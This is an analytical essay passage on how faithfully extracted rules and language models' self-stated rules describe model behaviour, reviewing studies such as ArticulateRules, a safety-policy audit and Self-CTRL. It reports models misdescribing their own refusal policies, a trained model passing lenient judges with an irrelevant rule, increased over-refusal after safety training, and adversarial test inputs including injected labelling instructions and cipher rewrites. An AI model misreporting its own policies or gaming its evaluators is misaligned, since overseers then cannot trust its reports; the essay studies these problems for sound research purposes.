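For some concepts, a more faithful rule doesn't have to be longer. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) measures length by the depth of the shallowest decision tree that approximates a concept. It assumes that the tests in the tree come from a family with bounded VC dimension, which limits how many ways the tests can divide up a set of inputs. If the depth needed for each level of accuracy has any limit, however fast that limit grows as the required accuracy rises, then a single depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every source of inputs. A tree of that depth might still be far too large for a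 person to read, and the tree may have to change when the source of inputs changes.

### Recent measurements

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules from small neural networks that make yes/no predictions from medical data. The method starts with 100 rule sets and combines and alters them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree best with the network. In some runs it also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. These runs keep a range of rule sets that no other rule set beats on both agreement and length, rather than applying a fixed penalty for length.

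The researchers trained each network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of a dataset and set aside the patients with extreme values. These are the average results on held-out patients from the middle 80%:

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy, no pressure on length | Conditions | Rules' accuracy, pressure on length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 38.6 | 94.7% | 1.5 |
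| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 132.4 | 89.3% | 7.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 102.9 | 72.4% | 5.8 |

Without pressure on length, the rules' accuracy levelled off slightly below the network's in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and split. Pressure on length made the rules far shorter without reducing their accuracy on held-out patients from the middle of the data by more than 0.8 percentage points. Most of the conditions in the long rule sets therefore added little or nothing to accuracy.

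But these percentages measure accuracy, not agreement with the network. Although agreement guided the search, the results tables don't include it, so we can't tell from them whether shortening the rules changed their fidelity.

The breast cancer row is an exception. The network was right about every patient there, so the rules' accuracy is also their agreement with the network. Agreement was 94.7% both with an average of 38.6 conditions and with an average of 1.5. Without a kappa, it is hard to know how much of this agreement is due to chance.

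For the breast cancer patients with extreme values, the network was right 75.9% of the time, and the rules, without pressure to be short, were right 90.9% of the time. Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a sign that the rules capture general principles. But the rules described the network poorly. Their answers must differ from the network's for at least 90.9 − 75.9 = 15% of these patients and, since there are only two possible answers, could differ for as many as 9.1 + 24.1 = 33.2%. A doctor who used the rules to predict the network's mistakes on these patients would miss many of them.

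The researchers also evolved rules using randomly generated patients labelled by the network. On real breast cancer patients from the middle 80%, these rules agreed with the network 92.7% of the time, down from 94.7%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest this is because the rules had to match the network's behaviour in areas where it had seen little real data. A rule of limited length may have to give up some fidelity on ordinary inputs to describe unusual ones.

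The number of conditions is also only a rough guide to how readable these rules are. "Age is over 60" counts as one condition, and so does a comparison of one measurement with another raised to a power. If several rules apply to a patient, the reader has to add up their weights to find the prediction. Kodavanti and colleagues didn't test whether doctors could follow the rules.

A comparison between two extraction methods gives further evidence that longer rule sets aren't always more faithful. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify items in a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. It compares its method with an earlier one, LogicXGNN, on the same networks:

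| Dataset | New method: agreement | Rules | LogicXGNN: agreement | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

Both methods used a tree depth of 12, so depth is again a poor guide to the number of rules. LogicXGNN's low agreement on PubMed isn't necessary for readability, since a much shorter set of rules describes the same network almost perfectly. On an artificial dataset, both methods reached 100% agreement, LogicXGNN with four rules and the other method with six.

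### Is an incomplete rule worth having?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. One of her reasons is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, making the model itself unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation is wrong about some inputs, and the person relying on it may not know which.

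If the shop found a short rule that matched its model exactly, it could use the rule instead of the model. But people often need to understand a model they can't replace, for example because another company owns it. And when no short rule is exact, replacing the model with a readable one may reduce accuracy. Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model would perform about as well, as NeuroRule's short rules did on the heart disease data.

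An incomplete rule can still be useful if its limits are reported alongside it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases that an explanation fits acceptably and flagging the regions where it is unreliable. The shop could write: "If a message reports a problem with an order or asks for a refund, and the problem isn't already solved, the model usually marks it (89 of 93 messages). We haven't tested this on messages in Portuguese." This rule applies only to messages that meet its condition, so it leaves out the other 907, including 11 that the model marks.

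Hybrid models use the rule itself to make some of the decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a version in which an algorithm chooses both a readable rule and the region of inputs it will handle, balancing accuracy, the rule's length and the share of inputs it covers. An unreadable model handles the rest. Within its region, the rule is completely faithful because it produces the output. This answers Rudin's objection for those inputs, but people whose cases fall outside the region still get a decision that nobody can read.

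Stating limits also makes a rule longer. "Except in Portuguese" is one more clause for the staff to remember, and it helps only if they can tell when it applies. A warning that the rule is unreliable for "unusual messages" would be shorter, but two staff members might disagree about whether a sarcastic complaint is unusual.

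## Rules that language models state about themselves

If the shop's model is a language model, the staff can also ask it for its rule. Suppose it answers, "I mark a message if the customer is unhappy with an order or customer service, even if they are being sarcastic." In a separate conversation, the same model is given the message "Wonderful, a third broken kettle" and doesn't mark it.

The shop can score this answer like any other rule. It makes the same predictions as the better rule from earlier, so it agrees with the model on 98.5% of ordinary mail but on only one in ten sarcastic complaints. Unlike the other rules, it came from the same network that made the decisions. But the model usually has none of its past decisions in its input when it states the rule, so the shared origin alone is not a good reason to treat the answer as inside information.

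The answer could reflect whatever in the network also drives the decisions. It could also repeat training texts, which contain many definitions of a complaint and descriptions of how chatbots behave. The shop can get a hint by asking a different language model how it would recognise a complaint. If the second model gives nearly the same answer, the first answer contains little specific to the shop's model, although it may still be right.

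### Correct definitions and faulty use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. When a definition was correct, they tested the model on that concept in three ways:

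| Task | Failure rate reported | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns differ for the first task because guessing would get half of the answers right. The researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than chance.

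The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme, and then correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

These failures of accuracy also count against fidelity here. Because the definition is correct, the model departs from it whenever it sorts an example wrongly. Some of the errors may be differences of opinion, since the psychology examples were Reddit posts labelled by experts.

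According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a good definition is more convincing from a person than from a language model because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions S a keystone if any human interpretation f that matches the correct interpretation f* on every question in S also matches it on all other questions. A language model may answer every question in S correctly and still differ from f* on other questions.

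The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also apply it. This seems safer for haikus than for the sunk cost fallacy, which many people could define but still miss in a long post. The point about models doesn't depend on the comparison with people, since the shop's model can give an excellent definition of a complaint without using it to sort messages.

### Stating a known rule

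A model can define a complaint from general knowledge, so a good definition doesn't show any knowledge of its own decisions. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reduces this problem by using arbitrary rules. Its dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of rule, such as "the input contains the word *lizard*" and "the words are in alphabetical order". Each ordinary input is a string of five words or numbers, labelled "True" if it fits the rule and "False" otherwise.

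The researchers scored a model's statement of a rule only if the model followed that rule, because a model that didn't could state the intended rule perfectly and still be wrong about itself. They checked whether the model followed the rule on ordinary inputs and on inputs altered by 15 types of attack. Some attacks changed a word's case, spelling or language, while others put spaces inside a word or added an instruction to label the input "True". The attacks also help settle what the rule means. For example, only an input with "DOG" in capitals can show whether "contains the word *dog*" depends on case.

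In one experiment, the models learned each rule from 64 labelled examples in the prompt. They then classified a new input, chose between two statements of the rule, or stated the rule in their own words. The table gives averages over the three rules that each model followed best on ordinary inputs:

| Model | Correct labels, ordinary inputs | Correct labels, altered inputs | Chose the right statement | Stated the rule correctly |
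|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 followed its rules almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state them. Most of this work was complete by June 2023, so the figures are not a guide to current models.

GPT-4's 72% is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. The labelled examples were in the prompt when GPT-4 stated the rule, so it could have worked out the rule from them, as any reader could. The researchers found that a person needed 16 examples to identify even the most complex rules. They call success on this test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

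In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3 further, first on 300 ordinary examples and then on 500 altered ones. They selected ten rules, and for each one the trained model correctly labelled more than 90% of ordinary and altered test inputs. When asked to state these rules, it was wrong in all 200 attempts. The researchers then trained it on correct statements of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten, and its best result was 40%. It did better when it only had to choose between two statements. After similar training, it beat chance on nine of the ten rules but exceeded 90% on only four.

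Many of the wrong statements included the right word but the wrong condition. For the rule "ends with *sharp*", one answer was "contains the word *sharp* and a noun". Sherburn and colleagues reviewed hundreds of answers by hand to see whether any described the model's behaviour better than the intended rule, and found none. They suggest that the extra training may have added something like a simple classifier at the end of the network, which the rest of the network couldn't describe, but they didn't test this.

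The trained model had practised on every type of attack, so its scores on altered inputs don't show what it would do with a new type. To find out, the researchers repeated the training with one type left out and tested the model on that type. They did this for the three attacks that had fooled GPT-3 most often:

| Attack left out of training | Rules on which accuracy still exceeded 90% |
|---|---|
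| Formatting marks, such as asterisks around a word | 3 of 10 |
| Spaces inside a word | 6 of 10 |
| An instruction to give a certain label | 10 of 10 |

On the formatting attack, most of the intended rules didn't describe the model well until it had practised on such inputs. This makes the 0% result slightly harder to interpret, because the model may not have been following exactly the intended rule.

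Passing every attack wouldn't prove that the model uses the stated rule, either. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that perfectly follows "contains the word *lizard*" might really follow "contains *lizard* or *zyrpluk*", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test includes. This is the "quus" problem again. They accept a rule if it is simple and predicts the model's outputs on a wide range of inputs. That is reasonable for scoring, but if the model used the longer rule, the test would mark a correct statement of it wrong unless someone thought to try "zyrpluk".

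### Auditing stated safety policies

Nobody knows the true rule for most things a chatbot does, including which requests it refuses. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) therefore compared models' stated safety policies with their responses. For each of 45 categories of possible harm, Mittal asked a model five questions: how it responds by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the phrasing of a request matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence.

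A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, sorted the answers into four types:

- absolute, if the model claims to refuse every request in the category
- conditional, if it claims to refuse unless a stated condition holds, such as permission from a copyright owner
- adaptive, if the framing also matters, for instance whether the request is for fiction
- opaque, if the answer is too vague to test

In new conversations, the audit gave the models requests from several existing collections. The most important was SORRY-Bench, which Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SORRY-Bench*. The version in the audit has ten harmful requests for each category and 20 rewritten versions of every request, including slang, other languages and ciphers. A program predicted "refuse" or "comply" from the type of rule, and left out requests for which the rule made no clear prediction. The score for a category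 is

score = (requests where prediction and response match) / (requests with a prediction)

and a model's overall score is the average over its categories. Opaque categories don't count. These are the results, with the number of categories of each type:

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Score | Refused original requests | Refused rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
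| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

The audit provides good evidence that some absolute rules are false. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, yet it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked, and this category had many other clear exceptions. Most people would see nothing wrong with writing the Hinduism post, so the mistake is in the stated rule.

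The scores are hard to interpret because the absolute, conditional and adaptive types all lead to the prediction "refuse" for every SORRY-Bench request. The score on these requests is therefore the share that the model refused. All 14,072 mismatches in the audit came from SORRY-Bench, so a model could get a high score by refusing often, even if its stated exceptions were wrong.

### How the sorting of rules affects the scores

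A rule's type makes no difference to the prediction for a SORRY-Bench request, but it apparently determines how many requests count. Mittal reports ten mismatches in ten requests for GPT-4.1's adaptive rule about religious posts, and 135 in 207 for its absolute rule about threats. The totals suggest that adaptive categories generally had about ten requests each. If all 32 did, GPT-4.1's average score of 0.636 on them would mean about 116 mismatches. This is close to Mittal's figure for adaptive rules, which is 6% of GPT-4.1's 1,879 mismatches, or about 113.

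The audit seems to have tested adaptive rules only on the original requests, and the other rules mainly on rewritten ones, which GPT-4.1 refused far less often. If DeepSeek-V3.1 had sorted GPT-4.1's adaptive rules as absolute, the predictions would have been the same, but the score would probably have dropped to about 0.3, close to DeepSeek's own. GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek and Llama may come mostly from how the rules were sorted.

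A second judge, GPT-4o, gave 156 of the 180 rules the same type as DeepSeek-V3.1 did. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also one of the four models under test, but the comparison showed no sign that its labels were biased towards its own rules. However, 18 of the 24 disagreements were about o4-mini's rules. GPT-4o labelled 13 of o4-mini's absolute rules too vague to test, in addition to the 13 categories already labelled opaque.

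In one of those opaque categories, o4-mini answered only, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." Leaving out such categories rewards a model for saying nothing where it might be wrong. Mittal therefore also multiplies the score by the share of categories with a testable rule, which gives o4-mini 0.800 × 32/45 ≈ 0.57, just above GPT-4.1. If 26 categories were opaque instead of 13 and the average score on the rest stayed the same, the result would be about 0.34.

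### Whether the requests fall under the rule

A response can break a stated rule only if the rule covers the request. For all four models, the stated rule was to refuse every request for "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning". Some of the test requests fit this description, such as one about persuading people to feed lilies to cats. Others were about hunting tigers or fishing for endangered species, which are harmful but do not involve poison. These fit "animal-related crimes", a category that Xie and colleagues describe, but the stated rule was narrower. Similarly, the audit counted advice on claiming part of a neighbour's garden as a breach of GPT-4.1's rule about burglary.

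Mittal checked the five lowest-scoring categories by hand and found that the requests matched their labels. The animal poisoning category had scores of 0.21 to 0.72, so it does not seem to have been one of the five.

The way the audit classified responses may also have lowered the scores. A program searched for 48 English refusal phrases and counted any substantial reply without one as compliance. Xie and colleagues count a reply as compliance only if it contains material that helps with the harmful request. The audit could therefore count a refusal in Tamil, or a confused reply to a message in cipher, as compliance when they would count it as a refusal. This might explain part of the drop on rewritten requests. The audit could also overcount refusals, because it included requests blocked by the cloud provider's filter, which are not evidence of the model's own policy.

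A simulator that reads the full text of each rule would avoid several of these problems. It could predict "refuse", "comply" or "not covered" for each request, and the requests could include some that the model would accept under the rule.

### Training the rule and the behaviour to match

When a stated rule and a model's behaviour differ, one can change either. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models in both directions. Explanation training, which changes the rule, works like this:

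1. Ask the model how it handles a certain kind of request, and collect several answers. Each is a candidate rule.
2. In a separate conversation, give the model a request of that kind and record its response.
3. Score how well each candidate rule fits the response.
4. Adjust the network so that it becomes more likely to give the higher-scoring rules.

Behaviour training keeps one rule fixed, collects several responses to the same request and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Mixed training does both.

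If the shop wants to understand its model, it should revise the stated rule to include the fact that the model misses sarcasm. If it wants the model to recognise sarcastic complaints, it should change the model. Earlier measurements of fidelity will then no longer apply.

### The coin experiment

Pres and colleagues first tried explanation training on a task with exact answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, between 10% and 90%. The training data included sequences of flips for all 100 coins, but the true chance of heads for only 50 of them. The trained model could generate flips for a coin, but it was poor at stating the chance of heads for the other 50.

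The researchers then used explanation training on 40 of those 50 coins. The model stated a chance of heads, p, and generated a sequence of flips in a separate conversation. If the flips had h heads and t tails, the score was

(h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

For 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated 0.7 chance of heads scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The score is highest when the stated chance equals the share of heads, so a vague or evasive answer gains nothing. An extra penalty discouraged the model from changing its flips.

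The researchers used R², the score used earlier for house prices, to measure how closely the model's stated chances matched its own flips. On the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten coins left out of explanation training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model told the true chances for the other 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten, so training on the model's own flips worked about as well as giving it the true chances.

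This is good evidence that training can improve what a model reports about itself. The chances were arbitrary, so the model must have learned them from its training on the flips rather than from general texts about coins. That training also shaped how it generates flips. The reports were still imprecise, with a typical error of about 15 percentage points on the ten held-out coins. With so few coins, the small difference from the comparison model means little.

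### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment used rules in ordinary language. The requests came from *SpecEval*, an audit that checks models against their developers' published guidelines rather than rules the models state. Pres and colleagues sorted the requests into ten categories, such as privacy and hate speech, and trained on eight of them. The model stated a rule for each category in two or three sentences, and copies of the same Llama model judged whether its responses followed the rule.

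Gemini 2.5 Flash then tested the rules in two ways. It read each rule and wrote requests that the rule said the model would refuse or accept, and the researchers checked whether the model did so. It also wrote 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules, and predicted the response to each one with and without the rule. The table gives the results of both tests:

| What the training changed | Model refused when the rule said it would | Normalised gain on borderline requests |
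|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −9% |
| Rules | 92% | 81% |
| Rules and behaviour | 91% | 66% |
| Behaviour | 62% | −29% |

Before training, the stated rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After explanation training, the rules raised Gemini's accuracy on borderline requests from about 73% to 95%. The model also complied with 99% of the requests that it would accept according to its stated rules.

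Behaviour training made the model safer but didn't make its rules more informative. The success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless messages from real users rose from about 1% to 10%, a larger increase than the paper's summary suggests. Without reading any rule, Gemini could predict the trained model better than the original. This left less room for a rule to improve its predictions, and the vague rules still misled it. So a low or negative gain from reading the rules doesn't mean the model had become harder to predict.

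### Vague rules and lenient judges

The coin score has a single best answer, but a judge reading ordinary language may accept a rule that predicts very little. In early versions of the training, the model often learned to state the same principle for every category, such as "be safe". A sympathetic judge can reconcile that with almost any response. The researchers introduced several controls:

| Shortcut | Control |
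|---|---|
| Stating a general principle | The question asks what the model will refuse, what it will accept and under which conditions |
| Relying on one judge's generous reading | Eight judges receive instructions based on different and conflicting moral views |
| Stating a rule about something else | The judges must answer "no" if the rule isn't relevant to the request |
| Refusing everything | During behaviour training, another judge penalises refusals that the rule doesn't require, and ordinary training in following instructions continues |
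| Changing the wrong side | When only the rule or only the behaviour should change, a penalty discourages changes to the other |

Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model on judgements of the explanation alone, with no response to check it against. On validation requests, the eight judges gave its rules a consistency score of 0.42, compared with 0.84 for explanation training, so checking the rule against actual behaviour made a large difference.

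Even with the controls, a model could still pass with an uninformative rule. In one example, a user asked for a company policy that gives an AI assistant the final say over which projects come first. The original model stated a rule about not revealing its inner workings, then wrote the policy. After explanation training, it still wrote the policy, but its stated rule for requests about human control over AI now prohibited instructions for credit card hacking, suicide and physical harm. All eight judges accepted this combination of rule and response. The rule may have passed the relevance check because it starts by naming the right category, but it doesn't describe what the model does with requests about human control.

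The judges decide whether a response follows the rule, not whether the rule predicts the response, which Pres and colleagues regard as the method's biggest limitation. If the shop's model stated, "When I read messages about orders, I never mark birthday greetings", any decision about a broken kettle would follow that rule, but the rule would not help predict the decision. The researchers tried asking the judges for predictions, but the small model they used gave too little useful signal.

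The rise from 36% to 92% needs careful interpretation for a similar reason. These figures measure the precision of the rules' predictions of refusal, which can rise when a rule covers fewer cases, as with the shop's narrow rule about refunds. Some of the new rules named only severe harms, and Gemini's matching requests included ways to obtain a stranger's Social Security number or engineer a dangerous virus. Most chatbots with safety training would refuse those. Gemini was told to write requests close to the boundary, but these two don't look close.

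The borderline requests are a better check because Gemini wrote them without seeing the rules. A rule that left out many of the model's refusals would score badly on them, so the increase to 95% suggests that the new rules describe the model's behaviour much better than the old ones. Part of the gain might come from the rules' general message that the model accepts almost anything short of severe harm. Comparing Gemini with a simulator that always predicts compliance would show how much the details of each rule contributed.

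The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which accepted nearly all the training requests from the start, so vague and specific rules fitted its responses equally well and the judges hardly disagreed. The trained rules scored well with the judges but improved Gemini's predictions only a little, and Qwen's refusals remained hard to predict. Pres and colleagues conclude that the training data need requests on both sides of the boundary. The shop would have the same problem if it used only messages its model doesn't mark to train the model to explain itself.

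### Reporting what influenced a decision

A model can also state its decision weights, meaning how much each feature counts in its decisions. The shop could ask the model how much a customer's mood matters compared with the problem they report. If the model answered that mood hardly matters, the earlier edits would contradict that answer, because making the mood cheerful changed the output for most messages.

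Pres and colleagues cite *Self-Interpretability*, a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, as evidence that models can sometimes describe their learned behaviour or internal states. The coins are a simple case of this task, since the model has to report a number that governs its outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer a narrower question, whether a particular edit to their prompt would change their answer. For example, after Gemma had given the wrong range for the function randomNum, one could ask it whether renaming "max" and "min" would change its answer. The researchers ran the models on edited prompts to see whether the answers changed, then trained them to predict this with a "yes" or "no". The trained models did substantially better than the originals on new cases, including prompts from a different source. They also improved on a task that was not in the training,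 in which the prompt contains a hint and the model has to say whether its answer would change without the hint.

Training the same models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave the weaker, mixed results described earlier. An open explanation requires the model to find the cause itself, while a yes/no question only requires it to judge whether a given cause matters.

Good results on a hint task alone can also overstate what a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only two on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues' own result on new prompt sources therefore matters more than a high score on one familiar test.

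None of this requires the model to observe its own workings. It might have learned general patterns about which edits change a language model's answers, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it has privileged access to its internal states. One test would be to train a second model on the first model's experiments. If the second model predicted the first model's answers as well as the first model did, the first would have no advantage in predicting itself. For the shop, it is simpler to edit the message and run the model again.
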